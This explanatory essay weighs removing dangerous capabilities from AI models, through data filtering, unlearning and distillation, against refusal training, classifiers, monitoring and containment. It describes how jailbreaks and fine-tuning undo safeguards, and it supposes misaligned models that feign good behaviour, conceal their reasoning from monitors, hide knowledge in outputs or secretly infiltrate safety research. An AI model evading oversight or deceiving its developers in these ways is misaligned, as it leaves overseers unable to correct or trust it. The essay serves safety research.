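# How much removing dangerous capabilities from AI models adds to safety compared with other safeguards

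## What capability removal is and which safeguards it is compared with

Capability removal means that developers try to make an AI model lack a specific dangerous capability, such as expertise in biological weapons or skill at breaking into computer systems. Most safeguards now in use leave the capability in place and try to keep people, or the model itself, from using it to cause harm.

The discussion mainly concerns large language models, which store what they learn in billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage of training on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), many of them from the internet. Shorter stages of training, known as fine-tuning, then shape how it behaves. Pretraining data includes hazardous material as well as useful material, and often the same knowledge can serve both beneficial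 and harmful ends. This is usually called dual-use knowledge. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, give the example of virology, which vaccine developers need but which would also help someone who wanted to synthesise a pathogen.

### Removal and suppression

Capability removal means that a capability is absent from a model's weights, whereas capability suppression leaves it in the weights but keeps the model from showing it. Suppose a user asks two models how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. One model refuses, which is suppression. The other gives a vague and partly wrong answer because it never learned the subject. An ordinary user gets no usable instructions from either. A persistent user, however, may get a full answer from the first model with a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets round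 safety training, for instance by putting the request in cipher or in a language that the training barely covered. No rewording can get that answer from the second model, because its weights do not contain the necessary knowledge.

A model's behaviour alone cannot show which of the two a developer has achieved. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the bilingual one recovered the language far faster. A third model, which started from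 random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. So the bilingual model's original weights still held traces of Korean that no test of its outputs could detect. The models had only 100 million weights, but a parallel experiment with arithmetic gave the same result.

In practice, researchers judge removal by how hard it is to reverse. Their main tool is adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker, or a tester playing one, trains the model further to bring back a removed or suppressed capability. By the natural standard, removal is complete when restoring the capability takes as much effort as teaching it to a model that never learned the subject. Removal is therefore a matter of degree. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, includes a middle grade between suppression and removal, in which the knowledge has weakened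 inside the model but an attacker can still recover part of it. Siddiqui and colleagues consider it an open problem to certify that a capability is absent and has not merely failed to appear. The common first check is WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that tests proxies for weapons-relevant knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model can score low on it whether the capability was removed or only suppressed.

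### Four families of method

Pretraining data filtering deletes text on a dangerous subject from the training data before training begins, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology in Deep Ignorance. Sorting the text is difficult because good labels are expensive at this scale and harmless documents often contain hazardous passages.

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. Developers use two sets of data: a forget set, whose effect on the model they want to remove, and a retain set, on which the model's performance should be preserved. One simple method trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set at the same time. Another pushes the model's internal activity towards a random direction whenever the hazardous subject comes up. A closely related technique, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing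 of harmful topics, chiefly to defend against jailbreaks.

Researchers disagree about which of these methods count as unlearning. In the strict sense, which grew out of work on privacy, an unlearned model must match one that trained without the forget set. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that if the deleted data also contributed to a useful ability, an unlearned model must lose that ability too, and a method that keeps it is suppression or editing. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes two separate terms and applies "unlearning" only where a well-defined body of training data underlies the concept. Safety researchers mostly use the word more loosely. Lee and colleagues, for example, treat the forget set as a curated sample of the unwanted capability, which need not come from the training data.

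The third family, unlearning followed by distillation, builds on the result with the Korean text. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. If the developer first unlearns the dangerous subject and then distils the result into a model with random weights, the wanted behaviour carries over, but most of the hidden capability that survived unlearning does not. Lee and colleagues also describe a variant that needs less computing power, which partly damages the unlearned model with random noise and then repairs it by distillation. Adding more noise removes the capability more thoroughly but takes more computing power.

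Gradient routing controls which weights may learn from which data, so that the chosen knowledge gathers in a part of the model that the developer can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of each layer of a small model for the unwanted subject. In one experiment, this was 1 attention head out of 32 and 64 hidden units out of 2,048. Text labeled "forget" could change only the reserved weights, while text labeled "retain" trained the rest of the model with the reserved part switched off. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The method's advantage is that it tolerates sorting errors, because unlabeled passages on the unwanted subject still changed mostly the reserved weights.

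Developers must decide to use filtering or gradient routing before pretraining begins. A developer who discovers a dangerous capability in a finished model must either retrain at great expense or use unlearning, with or without distillation. Methods from different families can also be combined. *DETER* (2026) adds suppression during pretraining to filtering, and reports that this makes the knowledge substantially harder to acquire by adversarial fine-tuning than filtering alone does. That result makes it harder to draw a sharp line between removal and suppression, which is another reason to classify methods by how much effort it takes to reverse them.

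### The other safeguards

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes the model's responses but not its knowledge. Developers have made it much harder to defeat, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites a competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems.

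Classifiers are separate models that screen the text going into and out of the main model. One can block a request before the main model receives it, and another can block an answer before the user sees it. Monitoring covers an account's activity over time, because a series of innocent-looking questions may add up to a harmful project. It also covers the actions and written reasoning of models that carry out tasks on their own. An operator who sees a problem can close the account or stop the task. Vetted access limits who can use the model by checking identities and restricting risky functions to trusted customers.

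Containment, or sandboxing, limits what a model can reach, for instance by denying it the means to post to the internet or edit files. A contained model therefore cannot do jobs that need such access. Alignment training is meant to act on a model's aims, but in practice it acts on behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what goals, if any, today's models have. Siddiqui and colleagues regard alignment as inherently context-dependent, since the same answer may be appropriate in a classroom but not for a stranger, and they want hard limits on capability as a backstop for when alignment fails.

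Defences in society act on the world outside the model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, software makers can fix vulnerabilities sooner, and governments can control the materials needed for a biological attack. The Singapore document promoted these defences to a fourth pillar of its agenda in 2026, on the grounds that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

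Developers seldom rely on any one of these. Defence in depth means using several safeguards together so that harm requires all of them to fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares it to the control of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut infections substantially. Extra layers help only to the extent that they fail independently. If a single trick defeats three layers, the three protect little better than one. Removal looks promising in this respect because rewording a request may get it past both refusal training and a classifier, but does not supply knowledge the model lacks. Removal is not completely independent of the other safeguards, though, because filtering and classifiers both depend on somebody having listed the hazardous subjects beforehand, and a subject missing from the list can get past both.

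### Three settings

How much of this stack survives depends on who is working against it, and with what access.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside testing found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Users of an open-weight model can delete any filter that came with it, and no operator can check who they are or watch what they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind, depending on the capability.

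With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and serves the model through its own systems. Someone who wants to misuse the model has to use prompts or, sometimes, a fine-tuning service that the developer sells. Casper and colleagues note that several published tampering attacks used such services. Theft of the weights would immediately put a hosted model in the open-weight setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but described it as doubtful that data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

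A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It can cause harm without a malicious user, and it may already be running inside the developer's own systems. The capabilities worth removing also differ from those that matter for malicious use. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, suggest removing a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how people train and assess it, because a misaligned model could use that knowledge to exploit its reviewers' biases or feign good behaviour.

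| Safeguard | Open-weight model, hostile user | Hosted model, hostile user | Misaligned model, run by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability removal | Remains until the user retrains the model | Remains | Remains unless the model regains or works out the knowledge |
| Refusal training | Lost to fine-tuning | Partly remains; jailbreaks get through | Unreliable |
| Input and output classifiers | Lost; the user switches them off | Remain, with gaps | Remain, with gaps the model may exploit |
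| Monitoring of accounts and actions | Lost | Remains | Remains for actions |
| Vetted access | Lost | Remains | Little use, as the user is not the threat |
| Containment | Lost; the user decides what the model can reach | Remains against harmful actions, not against harmful advice | Remains |
| Alignment training | Lost to fine-tuning | Partly remains | Has already failed |
| Defences in society | Remain | Remain | Remain |

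The open-weight column is the best documented. Even there, "remains" means only that a safeguard takes time to undo, because Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* ranks filtering training data as currently the hardest of those safeguards to remove after release, and Siddiqui and colleagues agree. The misaligned column is based more on reasoning than on cases. Monitoring remains available in the sense that the developer can still run it, but a model that conceals its intentions may defeat it.

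### How to count a contribution

A safeguard can be strong by itself and still add little to a system that has others. The contribution of removal is therefore the risk with all other safeguards in place, minus the risk when removal is added. If *R*(*S*) stands for the expected harm under the set *S* of other safeguards, then

contribution of removal = *R*(*S*) − *R*(*S* + removal).

Removal usually appears to add more safety when it is tested on a model with no other safeguards, because the result includes attacks that a classifier or an account ban would have stopped anyway.

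The value of removal therefore varies with the model and its other safeguards. For an open-weight model, *S* contains little besides defences in society, so most of the danger the model adds remains for removal to reduce. For a well-guarded hosted model, the other safeguards already reduce some of the danger, and the value of removal depends on how many attacks get past all of them but would fail without the removed knowledge. For a misaligned model, *S* consists mainly of containment and monitoring, which the model itself may be trying to defeat.

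The rule also means that removal cannot reduce risk by more than the model's capability adds. Even perfect removal leaves the world as dangerous as it would be if the model lacked the capability, because textbooks, search engines and rival models are still available. For misuse, the added risk depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available means. Where uplift is close to zero, even perfect removal adds almost no safety. Removal makes the world less safe if the lost knowledge would have helped defenders more than attackers.

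Much then depends on what counts as "other available means". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and technologies, and warns that small additions can accumulate into a large total over successive releases. Measuring removal one model at a time has the same problem. If ten open-weight models all contain the same knowledge of virology, each developer can truthfully claim that removing it from their own model would change almost nothing, although removing it from all ten might change a great deal.

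## The case that removal is a crucial safeguard

Researchers who call for capability removal rarely claim that it would be enough by itself. They argue that refusal training, classifiers and alignment training share the weakness of leaving dangerous knowledge in the model. Because removal takes that knowledge out, they expect it to work in some situations where the other safeguards all fail.

### Nothing for a jailbreak to elicit

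The simplest version of the case concerns jailbreaks. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the biology-filtering study by one of the groups that ran it, starts from the intuition that even a completely jailbroken model is of little use to an attacker if it is ignorant of the subject. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A harmful task requires some specific knowledge.
2. The model's weights do not contain that knowledge.
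3. The model cannot get the knowledge in another way, whether from the prompt, from its tools or by working it out.
4. Therefore no prompt can make the model give much help with the task.

The second premise is false for a model that merely refuses, because an attacker needs to find only one route to the knowledge that the developer hasn't blocked. Stephen Casper, a researcher who later co-wrote the filtering study, made this point in 2023, when new papers on jailbreaks were appearing rapidly. He also cited experiments in which as few as ten training examples undid a model's safety training. He explained that fine-tuning adds only a thin wrapper around the general-purpose mechanisms built during pretraining. Refusals have since become much harder to defeat, which leaves fewer attacks for removal to stop, but a successful jailbreak can still reach the knowledge.

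Refusals and classifiers also depend on judging what a user intends. A student and a professional hacker may ask the same question about a software flaw, and Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, points out that a developer can almost never tell which of them owns an account. Employees with legitimate access may also misuse a model. If the model lacks the knowledge, nobody has to guess the user's intentions, because neither the student nor the hacker gets a useful answer, although this means the student loses legitimate help.

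In 2024, Roger set out a fuller case for removal and a stricter standard for it. Earlier researchers had often judged unlearning by whether known jailbreaks failed to recover the knowledge, but a new jailbreak could overturn that judgment. He and Aghyad Deeb proposed a test that uses a set of unrelated facts the model should have lost. The tester trains the model on some of the facts and then asks about the rest. Learning one fact should not help with another, so if the model's answers about the rest improve, the knowledge was still in the weights. No method Deeb and Roger tried came close to halving the retrained models' accuracy on facts from pretraining. Roger concluded that the unlearning of the time was much closer to refusal training than to removal.

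He argued that removal would be valuable, but did not claim that developers could already do it. He thought it was possible and suggested several methods. One was data filtering. Another was to add false statements about the dangerous subject to the training documents, so that the model could not tell which of the things it had learned were true. He acknowledged that these statements might mislead honest users, and that somebody could compile a list of them.

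Robust removal would also benefit developers who must decide whether to deploy a model, according to Bruce Lee, the distillation paper's lead author. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account of that work, he notes that robust removal would allow safety cases based on inability. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Most safety cases have to show that a model will not do something or that other safeguards will stop it, but an inability argument shows that the model cannot do it. No current test can certify that a capability is absent, so a developer making this argument today would have to rely on retraining tests like Roger's.

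The third premise is the easiest to attack. In the filtering experiment, EleutherAI found that models with almost no knowledge of the subject answered questions nearly as well as unfiltered models when the prompt included the relevant scientific abstract. The argument from absence is therefore strongest for knowledge that an attacker lacks and could not easily look up. An attacker who can find the right papers has less need for a model trained on their contents, but may still want a model's help understanding them.

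### Weights that nobody can recall

The argument is more pressing for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights and users can strip away nearly all the other safeguards. EleutherAI notes that fine-tuning can undo refusal training even by accident. In its experiment, further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models gained no biological knowledge from the same articles. If this is right, the only protection left in the model itself is its lack of dangerous knowledge.

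The developer of a hosted model can respond to a new jailbreak within days by adding a classifier or closing accounts, but a developer who releases weights has to choose safeguards that will withstand every attack anyone invents for as long as copies exist. Removal suits open weights better than refusal training because a cleverer prompt will not defeat it. To restore the capability, an attacker needs suitable data, computing power and some skill in training models.

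The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, which announced the same experiment, reports that altered text models without safeguards are already widespread and that people have used open image generators to produce illegal material. Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, calls protecting open-weight models a "remaining massive challenge".

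The announcement overstates the result. It quotes Casper saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. But EleutherAI reports that every model's score improved after training on papers about biological risks, and that the filtered models still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one. EleutherAI claims that filtering makes models resistant to tampering, but does not expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data. It hopes the resistance will be enough against people who have little data. This more modest result is compatible with the argument from irreversible release, which requires only that removal outlast the model's other safeguards, even if a well-equipped attacker will get past removal too.

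EleutherAI publishes open-weight models and values the wider access, privacy and independent research they allow. For a developer with these aims, the realistic alternative to removal may be to keep the weights private, since no classifier could replace removal. If removal leads a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have kept private, the public gains an open model, but the total risk may rise because the model still has whatever dangerous capabilities the filter missed.

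### Limits that do not depend on good values

Removal could also help when a model's values are flawed, or when good values are not enough. Siddiqui and colleagues build on this to argue that developers should treat capability control as a goal separate from alignment. They define capability control as setting and enforcing limits on what a model may do, through its training data, its weights or the system around it. Removal is one way to do this, and a classifier that blocks every answer on a forbidden subject is another.

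Siddiqui and colleagues argue that because an aligned model adapts its answers to the situation, attackers can invent a situation, for instance by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. They conclude that some limits should not depend on context at all. For example, they would deny every user detailed operational guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, whatever the stated purpose. This conclusion also requires that no legitimate use of such guidance be worth the risk of supplying it to the wrong person, which is plausible for a recipe for a deadlier virus but much less so for virology in general.

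They answer two objections. One is that a perfectly aligned model would restrain its own harmful capabilities, making separate limits redundant. They reply that attackers could still manipulate even a perfectly aligned model through context. A well-meaning model cannot check whether someone describing a vaccine laboratory works in one, and a good liar can exploit its wish to help.

The other objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to remove the hazardous part without damaging the model's general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but consider it worthwhile to make a capability harder to bring out. They think an opponent with unlimited resources, the weights and the training data might still succeed, but expect most realistic opponents to have much less.

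Separating capability control from alignment also matters in practice. Developers who see capability control as a by-product of alignment are likely to rely mainly on the training that shapes behaviour, and to neglect both the data used before it and the controls applied after it. Treating the two as one goal also makes it hard to tell how much each worsens a model's performance. Alignment training often makes models somewhat worse at other tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of this loss comes from the capability limits included in the training. They cite models that refuse harmless requests as support, but have not measured the effect. If they are right, it becomes more important to find out whether removal can impose hard limits with less loss.

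The same paper does not show that removal is the best kind of hard limit. For hosted models, it recommends external controls against harmful answers assembled from harmless facts, because gaps in a model's knowledge may not prevent them. It favors controlling the training data when the weights are public.

Removal could also limit the harm from a misaligned model, even when no attacker is involved. Lee and colleagues, whose distillation experiments showed how to make unlearning harder to reverse, claim benefits for both misuse and misalignment. A model with harmful aims still needs knowledge to carry them out, such as how its developer monitors it or protects a data centre. Removing that knowledge limits what the model can do, whatever its aims. They acknowledge that a model might still work out some of what was removed, but argue that the risk is lower if removal makes this harder.

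In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee imagines a model that secretly aims to infiltrate safety research at a leading AI company but does not know where the relevant discussions take place or what a test environment looks like. He writes that the damage it can do is "bounded by its ignorance". If it tries to work out the missing details, it will have to do so step by step, and people may notice, provided that models continue to write out their reasoning in ordinary language.

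Roger had used the same idea to divide knowledge into two kinds. Some information would be very hard to rediscover, so removing it should help even against a model that can conceal its reasoning. Other information could be recovered with enough thought, and removing it helps mainly if someone is monitoring the model's reasoning. In the second case, removal and monitoring make each other more useful, because a model can use a fact it remembers without leaving any sign, but deriving the fact or looking it up leaves evidence that a monitor can find. By the rule for counting contributions, removal could then reduce risk more in a system with monitoring than in one without it.

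Roger also thinks removal is easier to check than other ways of limiting what a misaligned model can draw on. The retraining test trains a model to answer correctly, so it would be hard for a model to pass by pretending not to know. However, he does not expect removal to reduce the danger from radically superintelligent models, which could work out too much for themselves.

### Models that know only what they need

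These proposals all require someone to decide what is dangerous, which Casper's 2023 proposal partly avoids. He argued that an advanced model in a high-stakes setting should know only what it needs for its intended use, and called this scoping. Active scoping removes a list of specified capabilities, as most unlearning does, while passive scoping removes everything except the capabilities the model is supposed to have.

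Passive scoping may prevent failures that no one has foreseen. Developers can train a model not to do the harmful things they have thought of and tested for, but they cannot train it against a hidden trigger that no test sets off or a kind of misuse that nobody has imagined. A model that lacks capabilities outside its purpose is less able to do harm in either case. Casper wrote that if developers knew a model had never seen anything it could learn something unsafe from, "then AI safety is essentially solved", though he immediately added that there were obstacles.

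He wrote that many models would still need broad abilities, but that no model has to be able to do everything. An image generator, for example, can be useful without being able to make fake pornography of real people. He wanted removal to cover skills and tendencies such as dishonesty, as well as facts. Such removal is harder to specify, because a model probably has to understand deception to recognise when someone is trying to deceive it.

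Casper also set demanding standards for success. A model scoped to exclude knowledge of bioterrorism should fail tests of that knowledge, even in languages its training barely covered and after fine-tuning on a small amount of related data. It should be unable to give a would-be attacker much help even with the relevant papers in its prompt. It should still pass a school-leaving exam in biology. The filtering experiment later met some of these standards, but not the one about papers in the prompt.

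Passive scoping is most convincing for a model with a fixed task, such as handling insurance claims. It suits the largest developers' general-purpose assistants less well, because their appeal is that customers can use them for purposes the developer never planned. For those models, developers are more likely to compromise on a list of forbidden subjects.

### Estimates of the overall benefit

Supporters of removal seldom say how much risk they expect it to prevent. One reader of an online summary of the distillation paper guessed that the method might reduce overall AI risk by about 1%, especially if it became a standard tool at large companies. The reader put a question mark after the number and gave no calculation, but reasoned that the method would let companies control cheaply, and in more detail, which skills a model has.

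Taken as a relative reduction, the 1% guess means that removal would lower a 10% chance of catastrophe to 9.9%. A safeguard that others call crucial could have an effect this small on total AI risk if it greatly reduced only one part of that risk. If open-weight biological misuse made up 5% of the total, for example, a method that prevented a fifth of it would reduce the total by 1%. The guess is therefore consistent with the case for removal in particular settings, but gives that case very little support.

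Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes safety techniques that use distillation as "mildly to moderately promising" and their effectiveness as tricky to reason about. This assessment covers several uses of distillation, including capability control. That use is attractive because a developer who already has a strong model can choose which of its outputs to train the next one on, and can leave out subjects that the first model had to learn in order to become capable. Redwood Research warns that the new model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the old one's outputs, and that a scheming model might hide knowledge in them on purpose. Developers would also find it hard to predict which knowledge they will need, which gives them a reason to leave more of it in.

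Both judgements depend on distillation taking little compute. Bruce Lee suspects that no other low-compute method of removing a capability from a finished model will ever withstand a determined attacker. In his view, a capability is not a separate part that can be cut out, because the same weights support many behaviours. A developer has to rebuild much of that shared structure to remove it, and more rebuilding takes more compute. Distillation rebuilds the structure too, but many developers already use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. Carrying out the unlearning before distillation adds little compute for them, but considerably more for a developer who had no other reason to distil.

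## The case that removal will fail as models become more general, and the view that it buys time

The argument from absence requires that a model cannot get the missing knowledge from the prompt, from its tools or by working it out. Sceptics think that progress in AI will make this premise false. Their case runs as follows:

1. Most dangerous abilities are combinations of harmless ones.
2. The more general a model is, the better it combines what it knows.
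3. So as models become more general, a developer must either remove the harmless parts as well or accept that the dangerous ability will return.

Successfully removing a capability from a small model does not refute the forecast that removal will fail as models become more general, because small models are poor at combining what they know.

### Dangerous abilities from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues base the first step on a distinction between knowledge and capabilities. Knowledge usually means something local, such as a particular fact. A capability arises when many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, interact, so it is spread more widely through the weights. A model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might reconstruct an exploit from basic programming concepts. Similarly, if one way of making a dangerous chemical has been removed, the model might find a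 route that starts from other materials.

This makes it hard for a developer to decide what to delete. Barez and colleagues rank what a developer might try to remove by difficulty. The effect of particular training examples is fairly easy to remove, while general knowledge is harder because it comes from many documents. Knowledge that some people would use safely and others would use to cause harm is harder still. The hardest case is an ability that no single document teaches, such as solving problems by combining a grasp of language with reasoning. A developer cannot collect the texts behind such an ability into a forget set. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because a request to delete one person's data already identifies what to remove.

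A critic of unlearning illustrates the same difficulty with a simple inference. Suppose a developer wants a model to lose fact C, which follows from facts A and B. For example, a model that knows zebras are mammals and mammals are animals can work out that zebras are animals. The developer could remove A or B, but both are worth keeping. Disabling logical inference altogether would make the model useless. The remaining option is to train the model to reason normally except where A and B would yield C. The critic doubts that this can work, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules and a rule with one special exception is not simple. The critic expects that either the exception will be shallow, so that a reworded prompt or a little fine-tuning gets around it, or the training will damage the model's reasoning in general.

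Let *K* be the knowledge a model retains, and let *D*ₙ(*K*) be everything it can derive from *K* in up to *n* steps. Removing a capability C works only while C lies outside *D*ₙ(*K*). This set can only grow as *n* increases, so if a more capable model can work through more steps, its developer may have to cut more out of *K* to get the same protection. Small gains in reliability at each step also make a model much more likely to complete a long derivation. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a chain of 20 steps about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%.

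Some facts stay outside *D*ₙ(*K*) however large *n* becomes, because no amount of reasoning can reveal them. Examples are a password and the outcome of an experiment that existing theory cannot predict. The critic accepts that unlearning may work for private data, rare facts and clusters of knowledge with few links to other knowledge, but believes that much of what models know is too interconnected for unlearning to work.

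The critic cites abilities that have both good and bad uses. Writing secure code requires understanding vulnerabilities, and comforting someone in a crisis requires understanding emotions that a manipulator could exploit. These examples show that useful and harmful abilities overlap, but the argument requires that they be inseparable. If part of a harmful ability isn't shared with the useful one, a developer might be able to remove that part.

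In hacking, however, developers may want to keep the extra capability that attackers need. Kyle O'Brien, the biology-filtering study's lead author, started an online discussion about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. One participant argued that it is easier for models to spot and patch a flaw than to build a working exploit, because an exploit may require chaining several pieces together correctly with little feedback. If that is right, much of what an attacker needs beyond a defender's knowledge is the ability to carry out long tasks reliably, which ordinary customers also want.

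### The same machinery for useful and harmful reasoning

Deleting every relevant fact from a model would still leave it able to reason, as a reader objected when O'Brien announced the filtering study in 2025. A model that has never learned about bombs might be no help to someone who asks how to make one, but it might work out the answer from general physics if the same person asks for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. The reader argued that a model would reconstruct harmful knowledge with the same circuits that make it useful elsewhere, so a developer would have to remove physics and chemistry entirely or damage the model's general problem-solving.

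The reader conceded that language models had so far been bad at this kind of invention, and might always be, but gave two reasons not to rely on that. Language models might eventually reach general intelligence, and would then acquire the skill. The task might also need less invention than it seems, because ordinary text contains "shadows" of the deleted knowledge. A model could piece together a good deal about explosives from engineering principles, accounts of experiments, novels and news reports. Another reader found it almost surprising that filtering had worked, and took its success as a sign that the filtered models were not very smart.

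A bomb is a convenient example for this objection because its basic principles are ordinary physics, whereas dangerous biology depends more on results obtained in a laboratory. In a separate discussion, a commentator answered that humans had worked out every existing dangerous technology once, so a sufficiently intelligent model could do it again. But humans had laboratories and often took decades. A model with neither must rely on published results, which are much harder to reconstruct than to look up.

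Barez and colleagues add that a model's own safeguards may depend on the dangerous knowledge. A model that has lost its knowledge of security vulnerabilities may write them into users' code because it fails to recognise them. They also warn that combining several safety techniques can compound the loss of performance, and that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining may make models harder to change later. They conclude that unlearning is "one component in a broader safety framework, not a complete solution", and recommend that researchers develop other ways to control capabilities. Their paper is mainly a survey and presents several of these dangers as possibilities, without measuring how often they occur.

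Supporters of capability control accept much of this. In *Position*, Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that this recombination makes absolute guarantees very difficult. They also note that filtering works only if the developer finds nearly all the text that produces a capability. If the capability comes partly from harmless text, even a filter that catches every hazardous document will miss some of its sources.

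Evidence from Anthropic is mixed. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering out text about weapons of mass destruction cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, while preserving useful abilities. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at the company, later said it had decided that filtering was the wrong approach to chemical and biological weapons. Removing only very specific information had little effect, and he thought an effective filter would probably have to remove a great deal of ordinary biology and chemistry. Sceptics predict this dilemma, but Wei gave no figures, and his statement about broader filtering was partly a guess about work the company had not done.

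### How the lead author of the filtering study changed his mind

O'Brien's change of mind is the most informative, because he knew the evidence for filtering better than almost anyone. When he announced the study in 2025, he called filtering a promising way to prevent models from acquiring dangerous capabilities without obvious loss of usefulness. He thought that other simple changes to pretraining might also help, and urged safety researchers to put much more effort into them. He also stated the main limitation, which was that none of the defences his team tested could withstand an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with relevant documents.

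He was still defending filtering earlier in 2026. In response to Wei's statement, he asked how sophisticated Anthropic's filter had been and whether the company had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own experiments, adding more general biology documents had prevented most of the damage to useful knowledge. He accepted that filtering was far from perfect and might not keep working as models grew, but thought it could become an important safeguard.

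In autumn 2026 he wrote that filtering alone was not enough to make open-weight models safe, citing his own study and the later paper on open-weight risks that he co-wrote with Casper and others. An attacker can fine-tune a filtered model on the missing subject or put the information in the prompt, and he worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution anyway. He thought a robust solution would stop an open-weight model from learning the dangerous subject after release and from reasoning about it when a user supplies the material. He believed that nobody yet knew how to do this and that scaling up existing techniques would not be enough. Aggressive filtering might work for a time, but he expected it to fail as models improved.

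His experimental results had not changed, but part of his regret was about how the paper presented them. He feared that it was too optimistic, because it set out to show what filtering could do when it should have tried harder to show where filtering fails. He would now say that filtering succeeds in preventing a model from learning a subject, but that this is not enough when an attacker has the model's weights.

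O'Brien had also misjudged uplift. In 2025, he and his co-authors argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool would probably give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. If so, it hardly mattered that a filtered model could answer questions about documents in its prompt, since anyone who had the documents could read them. He now thinks this reasoning relied too heavily on the chatbots of the time. By autumn 2026 he was using agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, to run his experiments around the clock. They helped him enormously, even though he already knew how to program.

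The footnote treated a model as a source of facts, which provides no uplift once those facts are freely available. An agent also supplies labour and technical skill, so it can provide uplift even to someone who has every relevant paper. Removing facts from its weights leaves most of its value to an attacker intact. However, O'Brien's personal experience is weak evidence about biological weapons. He is an expert using agents for computer-based work, where the agents can check many of their own results. A novice who must grow a virus in a laboratory faces different obstacles.

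He still wants open-weight models to exist, because independent safety researchers can study them and could use them for AI labour if access to hosted models becomes scarce. But he worries that open-weight developers have only just begun to invest in the simplest protection and have neglected research on anything stronger. He urged them to start that research immediately if they think concern about dangerous capabilities could threaten the future of open models. He also hoped to write about the episode as a case study in how well-intentioned safety research can do harm.

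The replies were mostly about companies' behaviour. One reader, who had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers, asked which companies were treating it as a solution. EleutherAI had observed in 2025 that some developers reported filtering for safety, but none described their methods, how much data they removed or what effect it had, so readers can't tell from such reports how much protection a company expects from its filter.

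Another reader thought O'Brien's concern was misplaced. This reader believed that companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models under a stronger model's name, rather than models that are equally intelligent except in a few dangerous subjects. One example discussed was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had high benchmark scores and whose developer, Moonshot, reported filtering its data. The reader agreed that the model with those scores was important, but expected the weights Moonshot released to be those of a weaker one. If that is right, the released model would be less dangerous because it was less capable, not because its data had been filtered.

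One person replied that they had been pessimistic about filtering and had become more optimistic, but gave no reason. Another participant quoted Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, who had asked at a hearing with the AI Security Institute in October 2026 why models needed to be trained on everything. She suggested that models for specific public-sector tasks would be easier to contain. Her suggestion is close to Casper's proposal for passive scoping, and it responds to the second step of the sceptics' argument, because a deliberately narrow model has less to combine.

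None of these replies disputes O'Brien's technical claim that attackers can restore or supply the missing knowledge.

### The view that removal buys time

A safeguard that will eventually fail may still be worth having. Lee and colleagues accept that a model might work out some of the removed knowledge, but they expect a period in which models are dangerous enough to justify removal and not yet capable enough to rebuild what is missing.

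For a given capability, removal can delay the danger by at most the time between when a model with the knowledge becomes dangerous and when a model without it can rebuild enough to be equally dangerous. Lee and colleagues give two reasons to expect a gap. First, people find it harder to reason about a field in which they have no experience, and removal takes away a model's rules of thumb as well as its facts. Second, many harmful plans depend on specific details, such as the security arrangements at a particular data centre, that are difficult to work out from general principles.

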